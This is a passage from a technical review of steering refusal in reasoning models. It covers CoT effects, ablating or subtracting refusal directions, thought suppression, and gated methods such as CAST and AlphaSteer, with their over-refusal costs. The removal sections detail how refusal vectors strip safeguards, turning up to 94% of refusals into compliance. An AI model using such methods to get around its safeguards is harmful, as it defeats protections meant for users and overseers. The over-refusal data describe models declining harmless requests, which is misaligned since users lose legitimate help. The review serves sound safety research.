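If a model's decision is fixed before the CoT begins, answers that share a CoT should vary about as much as answers that share only a prompt. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in both cases, averaged over prompts.

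| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the CoT roughly halved the variation in the two R1 distillations and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS.

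Some of this drop would appear even if the CoT had no influence, because the standard deviation of five answers tends to be lower than that of 25. If the answers are independent and each is scored 0 or 1, the expected standard deviation is about 12% lower for five answers than for 25 when the model complies half the time, and about 38% lower when it complies 10% of the time. The averages therefore overstate the effect of the CoT, perhaps by a lot.

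Individual prompts give stronger evidence. On a request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused in all ten samples after each of three CoTs and complied in all ten after each of the other two, which would almost never happen if each response were a coin flip.

### Opening sentences that settle the outcome

To find which part of the CoT determines whether the model refuses, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts like this one, where the outcome depended almost entirely on the CoT. For 32 such prompts per model, they gave the model the first sentence of an existing CoT, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish ten times from each point. The variation among the ten outcomes fell sharply near the start of the CoT in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after one sentence, but gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

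They then started the Llama model's CoT with different opening sentences and sampled 15 completions from each. On the identity theft request, completions averaged a score of 0.00 when the opening began "someone is asking me" and 0.98 after a similar opening in which the model treated the question as its own puzzle. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which suggests that both models learned the association from R1's traces.

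Of the 28 published example openings, which cover six prompts, eleven describe the request as something that a user or another person wants. Each of those eleven averaged 0.11 or less in the Llama model and 0.15 or less in the Qwen model, while the other 17 ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 in the Llama model. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test this framing on its own, and six hand-picked prompts are too few to establish a pattern. But such a pattern would explain why an intervention at the first token can have such a large effect. If a vector leads the model to start by describing the request as someone else's, that description may influence the rest of the response.

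GPT-OSS behaved differently, which also limits how far the result generalizes. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. If so, its refusals would depend on surface features of the opening, unlike those of other reasoning models. But GPT-OSS is also larger and had explicit safety training, so distillation is only one of several possible causes of the difference.

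### Removing the refusal direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal vectors in all four models. They contrasted prompts that a model almost always refused with prompts it almost always answered, both drawn from the harmful and borderline set. These vectors should therefore track refusal more closely than vectors that contrast harmful with harmless prompts. They computed one version from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and the other from all the CoT tokens.

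The next table shows the results of directional ablation. The refusal rates cover 487 held-out prompts. The last two columns give the average score on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse.

| Model | Refusals, no ablation | Refusals, prompt direction removed | Refusals, CoT direction removed | Score, prompt direction removed | Score, CoT direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
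| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation removed most refusals on the full set, but it often worked only partly on the 24 prompts. In chat models, the same intervention removes nearly all refusals. Some of the shortfall in GPT-OSS comes from unfinished responses, which count as zero. With the prompt direction ablated, 39.9% of its responses to the 24 prompts never finished, compared with 2.4% without ablation. In the other three models, at most 2.7% were unfinished after either ablation.

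The choice of tokens made the largest difference in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the prompt direction was much weaker than the CoT direction. The prompt and CoT directions also generally had low cosine similarity. This is a problem for transfer because an instruct model writes no CoT, so its vector can only come from its prompt or answer. The part of refusal that the CoT direction captures may have no counterpart in the instruct model.

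Ablating the CoT direction also weakened the models' reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the ablated models on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (hard reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. The AIME results are noisy, but losses across so many combinations are unlikely to be chance. In chat models, by contrast, ablating the refusal direction had little effect on general abilities.

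These losses don't predict what adding a vector would cost. For the activations $x_a$ and $x_b$ of two tokens, activation addition preserves the difference along the refusal direction:

$$\hat{r}^{\top}(x_a + \alpha r) - \hat{r}^{\top}(x_b + \alpha r) = \hat{r}^{\top}x_a - \hat{r}^{\top}x_b.$$

Ablation sets both projections to zero, which erases the difference between them and any other information the model stored along this direction. The losses suggest that reasoning models use the direction for something besides refusal. Steering every token of a long calculation along it could therefore cause a different problem, by moving activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

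### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues separated a refusal vector's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. They took 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused without steering, subtracted a refusal vector taken from the model itself, and counted how many refusals turned into compliance.

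| Source of the vector | CoT | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original | 0% |
| End of the prompt | Original | 39% |
| End of the CoT | Original | 43% |
| End of the prompt | None | 70% |
| End of the prompt | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No steering | Rewritten under earlier steering | 48% |

With the original CoT in place, the vector changed fewer than half of the outcomes, even though it acted at every token position. When the model could rewrite its reasoning under steering, almost every refusal disappeared. Given the rewritten reasoning but no steering, the model complied with 48 of the 100 requests (last row).

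The two routes seem to reinforce each other. Steering with the old CoT changed 39 outcomes, and using the new CoT without steering changed 48. Even if those were all different requests, they would add up to 87, so at least seven outcomes changed only when the two were combined. But the excess is small, and the percentages appear to be the best results across layers, and the best layer may differ between conditions.

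Yang, Meier and colleagues interpret the rise from 39% to 70% as evidence that the original CoT restores the refusal. This is plausible, because that CoT ends in a decision to refuse. But they don't report how the model behaves without a CoT or steering. R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned nearly all of its behavior from examples with a CoT before the answer, so removing the CoT could make it less likely to refuse even without steering.

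The starting point is also hard to reconcile with other work on the same model. The model refused all 100 requests, which must be the whole of JailbreakBench, but in the experiments described earlier it answered 32% of JailbreakBench requests in one study and 45% in another. Yang, Meier and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token instead of sampling, which might account for some of the gap. The definition of refusal probably accounts for more. They classified responses with a safety model that agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses, whereas searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" missed 64% of the refusals. Reasoning models evidently refuse in more varied language than chat models, so any test of restored refusals needs a judge that can recognise those refusals.

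The result also appears to conflict with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding on the same model, where removing the prompt direction worked poorly. However, ablation stops when the projection reaches zero, while subtraction can push it well past zero towards compliance. Yang, Meier and colleagues' vector also probably contains more of the harmfulness vector than theirs, because it came from contrasting harmful with harmless requests. Subtracting it might make a request look innocent to the model, which would then write a CoT to match. Yang, Meier and colleagues noticed that the steered CoTs left out ethical objections that were prominent in the original ones, but they did not check this systematically.

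Whatever the exact mixture, a native vector from the end of the prompt has a large effect in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The failure to steer cognitive biases in the same model therefore isn't due to native vectors being generally ineffective there.

### Suppressing the chain of thought

Some R1 distillations also avoid a subject by skipping the CoT. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave three of them 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 on topics politically sensitive in China. The table shows how often the models used refusal phrases and how often they closed the CoT without writing anything in it.

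| Model | Refusals, harmful | Refusals, sensitive | Empty CoT, harmful | Empty CoT, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% |

Nearly all the refusals of sensitive prompts came with an empty CoT. For harmful prompts this was the exception. In the 7B model, fewer than one in five refusals of harmful requests skipped the reasoning. The distilled models therefore seem to have learned two habits from their training data, a quick one for political topics and a slower one for harmful requests that passes through the CoT. (The refusal counts rely on matching phrases, so they are probably too low.)

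The quick habit is easy to measure because it depends on one token. After the marker that opens the CoT, a single line break means that the model will reason, and a double one means that it will skip to the answer. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by the difference between the two probabilities and used the scores to weight the activations, which gave a thought-suppression vector for the 7B model. To steer, they first removed the existing component along the vector and then added a chosen amount:

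$$x' = x - \mathrm{proj}_v(x) + \lambda v^{*}, \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where $v^{*}$ is the vector scaled to the largest projection they expected to see. The projection is measured from a neutral reference point, so $\lambda = 0$ leaves the model undecided. Positive values made an empty CoT more likely, negative values made normal reasoning more likely, and at zero the two were about equally probable.

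This is a clear case of a native vector working in both directions at the first token of a distilled model's CoT. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) similarly reports that adding or subtracting native vectors in R1 distillations makes backtracking and expressions of uncertainty more or less frequent. Both results concern behaviours that the models already show often, so neither establishes whether a vector can make a distilled model refuse a request that it would normally answer.

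Thought suppression is also not a good substitute for a refusal vector. In the 7B model, about 44% of responses to sensitive prompts had an empty CoT but no refusal phrase. Many of these responses repeated a government position. Similarly, a model that stops thinking about a harmful request might answer it sooner instead of refusing.

### Adding caution before or during the first steps

Two studies from 2026 try to make reasoning models safer, which is closer to the repair. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, steered R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without distillation. They wrote 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy, and had judge models score CoTs and answers under each one. For principle $k$, they averaged the activations of examples with safe and unsafe verdicts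 to get $\mu_k^{\text{safe}}$ and $\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}$. The vector $v_k$ points from the unsafe average to the safe one and has length one. They add it only when the current activation lies closer to the unsafe average by more than a margin $\delta$:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert x - \mu_k^{\text{safe}}\rVert - \lVert x - \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert > \delta\big]\, v_k.$$

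They tested this gated steering on 2,000 prompts from the same sources as the training data and another 2,000 from new sources. Each cell below gives the number of unsafe outputs before and after steering.

| Model | CoTs, same sources | Answers, same sources | CoTs, new sources | Answers, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
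| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU. The smaller distillation kept its GSM8K score but lost more on BBH, and MiMo lost more accuracy overall. These tests are much easier than AIME, so the 7B model's good result may not hold for long derivations.

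In a smaller comparison, steering lowered the unsafe rate more with the gate than without it. Gated steering lowered the 1.5B model's rate from 0.60 to 0.15, but applying all 20 vectors to every prompt lowered it by only 0.05. The 7B model's rate fell by 0.40 with the gate and by 0.25 without it. All these figures are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that the comparison used only about 20 prompts.

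More surprisingly, Li and colleagues got their best results by injecting the vectors only once, at the last layer, while the model processed the prompt. Continuing the injection during generation made the 1.5B model less safe and sometimes made the 7B model write nonsense. If they changed the last layer's output, no later layer could process the vectors, so the injection could directly alter only the choice of the first generated token. It could affect the rest of the response only through that token. An effect from such a small change would fit what Yamaguchi and colleagues found about opening sentences.

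However, it is doubtful whether these vectors restore refusals. A refusal vector points from harmless prompts to harmful ones, while these point from unsafe examples to safe ones. An example can count as safe under the principle on child safety just because it has nothing to do with children, so the vectors may steer the model away from a dangerous topic instead of making it refuse. Li and colleagues counted unsafe content, not refusals, so their main results don't show whether the model refused or gave a harmless answer to some other question.

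*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) inserts a cautionary phrase into the model's reasoning. Its method, SafeThink, runs a safety classifier on every reasoning step of a model that takes images as well as text. When a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink discards it and makes the model continue from the phrase "Wait, think safely". Averaged over the models, this lowered the ASR from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, barely changed (63.51% to 63.46%). The low ASR is more impressive because an attack counted as successful if any of three attempts produced harmful content in either the CoT or the answer. The MathVista result is less impressive because a question about a bar chart should rarely trigger a classifier for harmful content.

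To test timing, Ghosal and colleagues allowed the phrase only within the first few steps. In the three combinations of model and benchmark they examined, most of the fall in ASR came from interventions in the first three steps. They also found that "Wait, think again" did not lift the safety score above the threshold, while similar phrases containing the word "safely" did. So interrupting the model isn't enough, at least for these models. This is useful evidence for interpreting the first-token experiments with transferred vectors, where the benefit might have come from disrupting the opening.

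Sampling alone did not help either. Without the phrase, drawing 20 candidates for the next step and keeping the safest still left the score below the threshold, whereas two candidates were enough once the phrase was added. The phrase therefore made a safe continuation likely on attack prompts where the models otherwise had almost no chance of producing one. A vector would have to shift the probabilities by a similar amount.

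### From removing refusals to restoring them

The experiments on R1-Distill-Llama-8B suggest that a refusal vector should act early enough to change what the model writes in its CoT. Steering reversed 39% to 43% of refusals when the text of the CoT was left unchanged, compared with 94% when the model could write a new one. If the same holds for steering toward refusal, a vector added only at the end of the CoT, at the refusal cliff, would fail to prevent many harmful answers.

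Steering can work early in a response without continuing throughout it. In the removal experiment, keeping the steered CoT but switching off the vector for the answer cut compliance from 94% to 48%, so the vector still had an effect after the CoT was complete. Yet injecting refusal vectors from an instruct model at a single generated token prevented most of the same reasoning model's harmful answers. The studies used different vectors and prompts, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that starting a refusal may take less steering than suppressing one. The Tulu vector was also better at adding refusals than at removing them. Once a reasoning model's CoT contains a reason to decline, that text also supports the refusal.

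Some evidence also suggests that steering works about equally well in both directions. In the earlier test on JailbreakBench, adding the transferred vector to R1-Distill-Llama-8B prevented a net 53% of the harmful answers, and subtracting it removed a net 55% of the refusals. Cyberey and Evans also steered instruct models in both directions. With a native vector, they lowered the average refusal probability of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on JailbreakBench from 0.92 to 0.11, and raised it on harmless Alpaca instructions from 0.01 to 0.93.

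The prompts can still differ even when the averages are similar. Removal experiments start from requests that the model refuses, so it must already detect something wrong with them and be able to decline. A repair has to work on requests that the model answers, and it may have failed to detect the harm in some of those. The vector would then have no objection to strengthen, and might produce a refusal without a reason or a CoT with an invented one.

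Reversing the experiment by Yang, Meier and colleagues would settle much of this. A researcher would add the refusal vector on harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B answers, then count refusals with the CoT held fixed, removed and rewritten. The test would also include an unsteered run without a CoT. Repeating it with a vector from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would show how much of the native vector's effect the transferred one reproduces. If the rewritten CoT again made most of the difference, engineers should steer from the start of the reasoning. If the vector worked nearly as well with the original CoT, they could steer only after the reasoning is finished.

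## Side effects: over-refusal and reasoning quality

A vector that restores refusals may also make the model refuse harmless requests and make mistakes in long calculations. An experiment that counts only restored refusals would miss these side effects and make almost any strong vector look good. Researchers have several methods for limiting the side effects, but developed most of them on instruct models.

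### Why a fixed vector causes over-refusal

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that a model gives every prompt a refusal score and refuses when the score passes 2. Harmful prompts average 1, harmless prompts average −1, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Steering adds the same amount $\delta$ to every score. For prompts with an average score of $\mu$, the refusal rate is then

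$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi(\mu + \delta - 2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column adds borderline harmless prompts, which merely sound dangerous, with an assumed average of 0.

| Added to every score | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Borderline harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% |

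Adding 1.5 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 2 to 0.5. It doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones any better, since a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time with or without steering. The rarer harmful requests are, the more wrongful refusals there are for each additional harmful request refused. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the rest are of the easy kind, there are about 120.

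The example assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that a single score determines the outcome, and that steering shifts the score by the same amount for every prompt, but real networks may violate all of these assumptions. Normalisation rescales activations, so the same vector can affect some prompts more than others. Several directions can contribute to refusal, and in a reasoning model steering may also change the CoT, which in turn affects whether the model refuses.

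Still, there is evidence that safety and over-refusal rise and fall together. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested six instruct models steered with vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness. In five of the models, vectors closer to the refusal direction lowered attack success more, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 under one attack. In Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which happened to align with the refusal direction, also sharply raised the false refusal rate. A self-awareness vector that pointed in the opposite direction lowered it.

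In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on three instruct models: a fixed refusal vector; CAST, which steers only when a condition is met; and their own method, AlphaSteer, which learns a map from activations to steering vectors. The safety column gives the share of jailbreak prompts the model resisted, averaged over seven attacks. The XSTest column gives the share of safe prompts it answered.

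| Model | Steering | Attacks resisted | XSTest answered | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
| | Fixed vector | 100% | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| | CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| | Fixed vector | 100% | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
| | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
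| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 44% | 79% |
| | Fixed vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 43% | 79% |

The fixed vector stopped nearly every attack, but its side effects differed between models. Llama refused almost all the safe XSTest prompts but still solved most of the mathematics problems it could solve before. Qwen answered most of the XSTest prompts but solved almost no mathematics problems. Both patterns are hard to explain with a single score and a single threshold. Qwen's answers probably got worse in general, since its win rate against the unsteered model was only 4.5% on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions where 50% means equal quality.

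A gate reduces false refusals only if it uses information that the refusal score lacks. In the illustration, suppose the gate adds 2 only to prompts that already score above 0. The model then refuses every prompt above 0, which is 84.1% of harmful and 15.9% of harmless prompts, exactly as if it had added 2 to all of them. This gate does avoid disturbing the answers to prompts that score below 0. If a separate harmfulness score put the two averages four standard deviations apart, a gate set midway between them would switch on for 97.7% of harmful prompts and only 2.3% of harmless ones.

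### Switching steering on with a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which uses two vectors. For the refusal vector $v$, they attached typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies to 100 Alpaca instructions and extracted the main direction of difference. Since both sides use the same harmless instructions, this vector should contain little about harmfulness. For the condition vector $c$, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions. The rule is

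$$x' = x + f\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(x, \mathrm{proj}_c\,x) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c\,x$ is the part of the activation along $c$ and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold $\theta$ and whether steering requires a similarity above or below it.

The similarity simplifies to $|x \cdot c| / (\lVert x\rVert \lVert c\rVert)$, the absolute value of the cosine between $x$ and $c$. An activation can therefore trigger the gate whether it points towards the harmful side or away from it. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection, but that doesn't restore the sign.

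In the comparison by Sheng and colleagues, CAST lowered XSTest scores by at most six points but wiped out the scores on both mathematics tests. They attribute the lost mathematics scores to the gate, which misclassified mathematics problems as malicious prompts. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same collapse in its own runs. Each table cell gives the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct second.

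| Steering | XSTest answered | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% / 96.8% | 31.8% / 47.2% | 74.6% / 82.9% |
| CAST | 87.6% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 3.0% | 0.4% / 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 94.4% / 90.4% | 31.2% / 13.6% | 71.8% / 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8% / 74.4% | 34.8% / 43.6% | 73.8% / 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6% / 95.2% | 32.2% / 48.0% | 74.3% / 83.2% |

For Llama, the grid search selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. These settings separated the harmful and harmless prompts used in the search but classified many mathematics problems as harmful. The harmless examples for a reasoning model's gate should therefore include mathematics and code. Raising the threshold is a less reliable fix. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a stricter CAST gate often left steering off, so even a much larger coefficient had little effect.

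By contrast, SafeSwitch, which uses a probe to decide when to steer, left mathematics performance mostly intact but made the models refuse 15 to 22 percentage points more of the safe XSTest prompts. A method can evidently do well on one kind of harmless prompt and still do badly on another.

Kwon and colleagues' own method, ALTSTEER, largely avoided both losses. It steers only when the activation, averaged over layers, already aligns with the refusal direction. This works for a model that still refuses, but in a reasoning model that has lost the refusal signal, ALTSTEER would not steer on many of the requests where refusals need restoring. It also aims to add safe alternatives to refusals rather than increase refusals, and Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 93.5% to 92.3%.

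Lee and colleagues tested CAST on nine chat models, none of them a reasoning model, and Kwon and colleagues used only instruct models.

### Setting the strength from the input

CAST steers every selected prompt equally hard. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the strength instead:

$$x' = x + \lambda_r v_R + \lambda_c v_H, \qquad \lambda_r = w_r p_R + b_r, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c p_H + b_c.$$

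Here $p_R$ and $p_H$ are the activation's positions along two directions, measured from the average harmful prompt that the model answers. The refusal direction $d_R$ runs from answered harmful prompts to refused ones, and the harmfulness direction $d_H$ runs from answered harmful prompts to answered harmless ones. The push towards refusal grows with the prompt's distance from refusal, while the counter-push towards compliance grows with how harmless the prompt looks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues fit the four constants $w_r$, $b_r$, $w_c$ and $b_c$ on prompts for which they had found the strength that changes the model's decision.

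They set $v_R = d_R$ and $v_H = d_R d_R^{\top} d_H$, so the formula reduces to

$$x' = x + (\lambda_r + k\lambda_c)\,d_R, \qquad k = d_R^{\top} d_H.$$

AdaSteer therefore measures two things but moves the activation along only one line. Any advantage it has over a shifted threshold would come from the harmfulness measurement.

AdaSteer raised the share of attacks resisted from 38.1% to 91.9% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 41.4% to 91.7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 30.3% to 85.9% in Gemma-2-9B-it. The share of safe prompts answered, averaged over XSTest and the similar OKTest, rose by 3.5 points in Llama and 6.6 in Gemma but fell by 3.9 in Qwen. AlpacaEval win rates stayed between 48% and 50%. These safety figures aren't comparable with those in Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer table, even for the same model. Unsteered Qwen resisted 92% of attacks using AIM, a role-play jailbreak, in the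 AdaSteer tests but 25% in the AlphaSteer tests.

The AlpacaEval scores also did not reflect a serious problem with Qwen. When Kwon and colleagues applied AdaSteer, the model lost most of its mathematical ability, but its win rate remained at 48.4%. Its refusal rate on plain JailbreakBench requests also fell from 95% to 71%. Llama kept nearly all its mathematical ability, so the failure seems to depend on how well the fitted constants suit a given model.

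Zhao, Guo and colleagues didn't test AdaSteer on a reasoning model. The method steers every layer at every token, so in a reasoning model it would also steer the whole chain of thought.

### Mapping harmless activations to zero

AlphaSteer replaces the vector and gate with a learned matrix $\Delta$:

$$x' = x + \lambda \Delta x.$$

The matrix $\Delta$ should map activations from harmless prompts to zero and those from malicious prompts to the refusal vector. If these activations form the columns of $H_b$ and $H_m$ respectively, and each column of $R$ is a copy of the refusal vector, the goals are $\Delta H_b \approx 0$ and $\Delta H_m \approx R$.

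Sheng and colleagues first find the directions in which harmless activations have almost no component, and build a matrix $P$ that keeps only those. If harmless activations varied only along the first two of three coordinates, for instance, $P$ would keep the third. They then set $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$ and solve a regularised least-squares problem for $\tilde{\Delta}$:

$$\min_{\tilde{\Delta}}\; \lVert \tilde{\Delta} P H_m - R \rVert + a \lVert \tilde{\Delta} P \rVert,$$

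where $a$ controls how strongly the second term discourages overfitting. With many varied harmless prompts, few or no directions are completely empty, so they treat the directions with the least harmless activity as empty. The push on harmless prompts is therefore small but not exactly zero.

AlphaSteer has the best balance of safety and side effects in the comparison. It resisted 92% to 98% of attacks, lowered XSTest scores by at most 2.8 points and changed mathematics scores by at most three points. The mathematics scores are all whole numbers, so each test probably has about 100 problems, and a two-point change may be a difference of just two problems.

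Sheng and colleagues list the map's effect on large reasoning models as unknown. They take $H_b$ from the last token of each prompt, so if the map also runs during the CoT, it will be applied to thousands of activations from positions that were not used to compute $P$. Activations from the CoTs of solved mathematics problems could be added to $H_b$, but more varied harmless data leaves fewer empty directions for detecting harmful prompts. For a transfer, $R$ could hold the instruct model's vector, but $H_b$ and $H_m$ should come from the reasoning model, because the map has to tell prompts apart using that model's activations.

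### Training the vector to limit its side effects

Another option is to change the vector itself. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, did this for vectors that steer corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, which had the side effect of weakening refusals. (They call their method CAST too, but it is unrelated to conditional steering.) They learn a unit direction $q$ and remove it from the steering vector, $v^{*} = v - qq^{\top}v$, choosing $q$ to solve

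$$\min_q\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false}} \le 0.$$

$L_{\text{safety}}$ penalises lost refusals on harmful prompts, $L_{\text{effect}}$ penalises changes to the intended behaviour, and $L_{\text{false}}$ measures any increase in the probability of refusal words on harmless prompts. During training, the weight on each limit grows while the vector violates it and shrinks once the vector satisfies it.

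With the original vectors, the average attack success rate was 35.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 26.8% in the 14B version and 12.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cleaned vectors lowered it to 15.7%, 7.5% and 2.3%, close to or below the rates without steering. False refusals rose by at most 1.5 points on Alpaca and 3.2 on XSTest. Li and Kasneci measured utility mainly by the strength of the intended behaviour, which averaged 88% to 113% of the original effect.

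They also tested the method without its false-refusal limit. With the corrigibility vector in Llama, the full method left the ASR 1.6 points above the unsteered model's and false refusals 1.8 points below. Removing the limit lowered the ASR by 1.4 points, to 0.2 points above the unsteered model's, but raised false refusals by 15 points, to 13.2 points above. Dropping the limit on behaviour as well raised false refusals by 50.4 points.

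Adapting this to a refusal vector would mean training it to produce refusals on harmful prompts while limiting false refusals and changes to the CoT in mathematics. This couldn't work under the assumptions of the threshold example, where any fixed vector shifts all scores equally. The training would have to find a direction that the later layers respond to more strongly on harmful prompts. It would also need a new measure of refusal. Li and Kasneci tested only instruct models and look for words like "I" and "cannot" in the first four tokens, but the R1 distillations nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright".

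### Easy and borderline harmless prompts

In the threshold example, adding 1.5 makes the model refuse 6.7% of the easy harmless prompts but 30.9% of the borderline ones. A good Alpaca score, such as SPECTRA's, is therefore little evidence of how a model handles borderline requests like those in XSTest and OR-Bench.

Results also depend on the prompts used to build each method. AdaSteer takes its harmless examples from OR-Bench and fits the counter-push on OR-Bench prompts that the model wrongly refused. This is sensible, but it gives AdaSteer an advantage on XSTest over a gate built from Alpaca. A fair comparison would give each method the same harmless training prompts and test it on prompts from another source. *PatchBench* (2026) isolates the gate's effect by applying the same refusal vector at the same strength with and without CAST's condition.

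With XSTest's 250 safe prompts and a false refusal rate of 10%, the standard error from the choice of prompts is about 1.9 points. A change of one or two points therefore means little unless the experimenters compare the same prompts before and after steering. They should also report results on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, since a model that answers everything has no false refusals. To cover practical use, they might add security tasks. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that safety-tuned models are especially prone to over-refusal in system hardening and malware analysis, where a wrongful refusal can have serious consequences.

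### Errors in judging refusals

Phrase matching is particularly unreliable for reasoning models. On the 50 human-labelled responses in *Beyond a Single Direction*, it identified every compliant response but only 36% of refusals. The study's safety classifier, a guard model, identified 84% of refusals and 88% of compliant responses. The overall accuracies imply 25 responses of each kind, so phrase matching found 9 refusals and the guard model found 21. With so few examples, the true share of refusals that phrase matching identifies could plausibly be between 18% and 57%.

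These errors can seriously distort a false refusal rate. If a judge recognises a share $s$ of refusals and a share $c$ of compliant responses, a true refusal rate $p$ produces an observed rate of

$$o = sp + (1-c)(1-p).$$

With phrase matching at $s = 0.36$ and $c = 1$, an observed refusal rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 28%. With the guard at $s = 0.84$ and $c = 0.88$, a true rate of 5% would appear as 15.6%, because the guard mislabels 12% of the many compliant answers. The guard works better than phrase matching on harmful prompts, where refusals are common, but it could greatly overstate the refusal rate on harmless prompts, where refusals are rare. Its errors may also differ on harmless prompts, since the labelled set contained only harmful requests, so researchers should label a sample of harmless responses too.

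Using different judges for attack success and over-refusal can also skew the measured trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues measured attack success with a guard model but over-refusal on XSTest with string matching. If a model that learned to reason about safety refuses in less standard wording, string matching would undercount its false refusals.

Judges also need a category for broken text, such as the "incomprehensible" label that Li, Fastowski and colleagues used alongside "safe" and "jailbroken". *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows why this category matters. It steers reasoning models on both jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and scores the responses with phrase matching and a manual check of samples. GPT-OSS refused 53% of jailbreaks at a very high coefficient, but its responses to harmless prompts failed the manual check,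 so its false refusal rate couldn't be established.

### What a fair test of reasoning needs

The mathematics tests above are too easy or allow too few tokens to show whether steering damages long reasoning. GSM8K contains school problems, and Kwon and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, while a reasoning model may need thousands. *Self-Guard* (2026), which steers reasoning models with a safety vector, uses a more suitable set that includes AIME, MATH and GPQA. AIME and GPQA are hard enough to reveal such damage, and MATH500 has enough problems to detect smaller changes.

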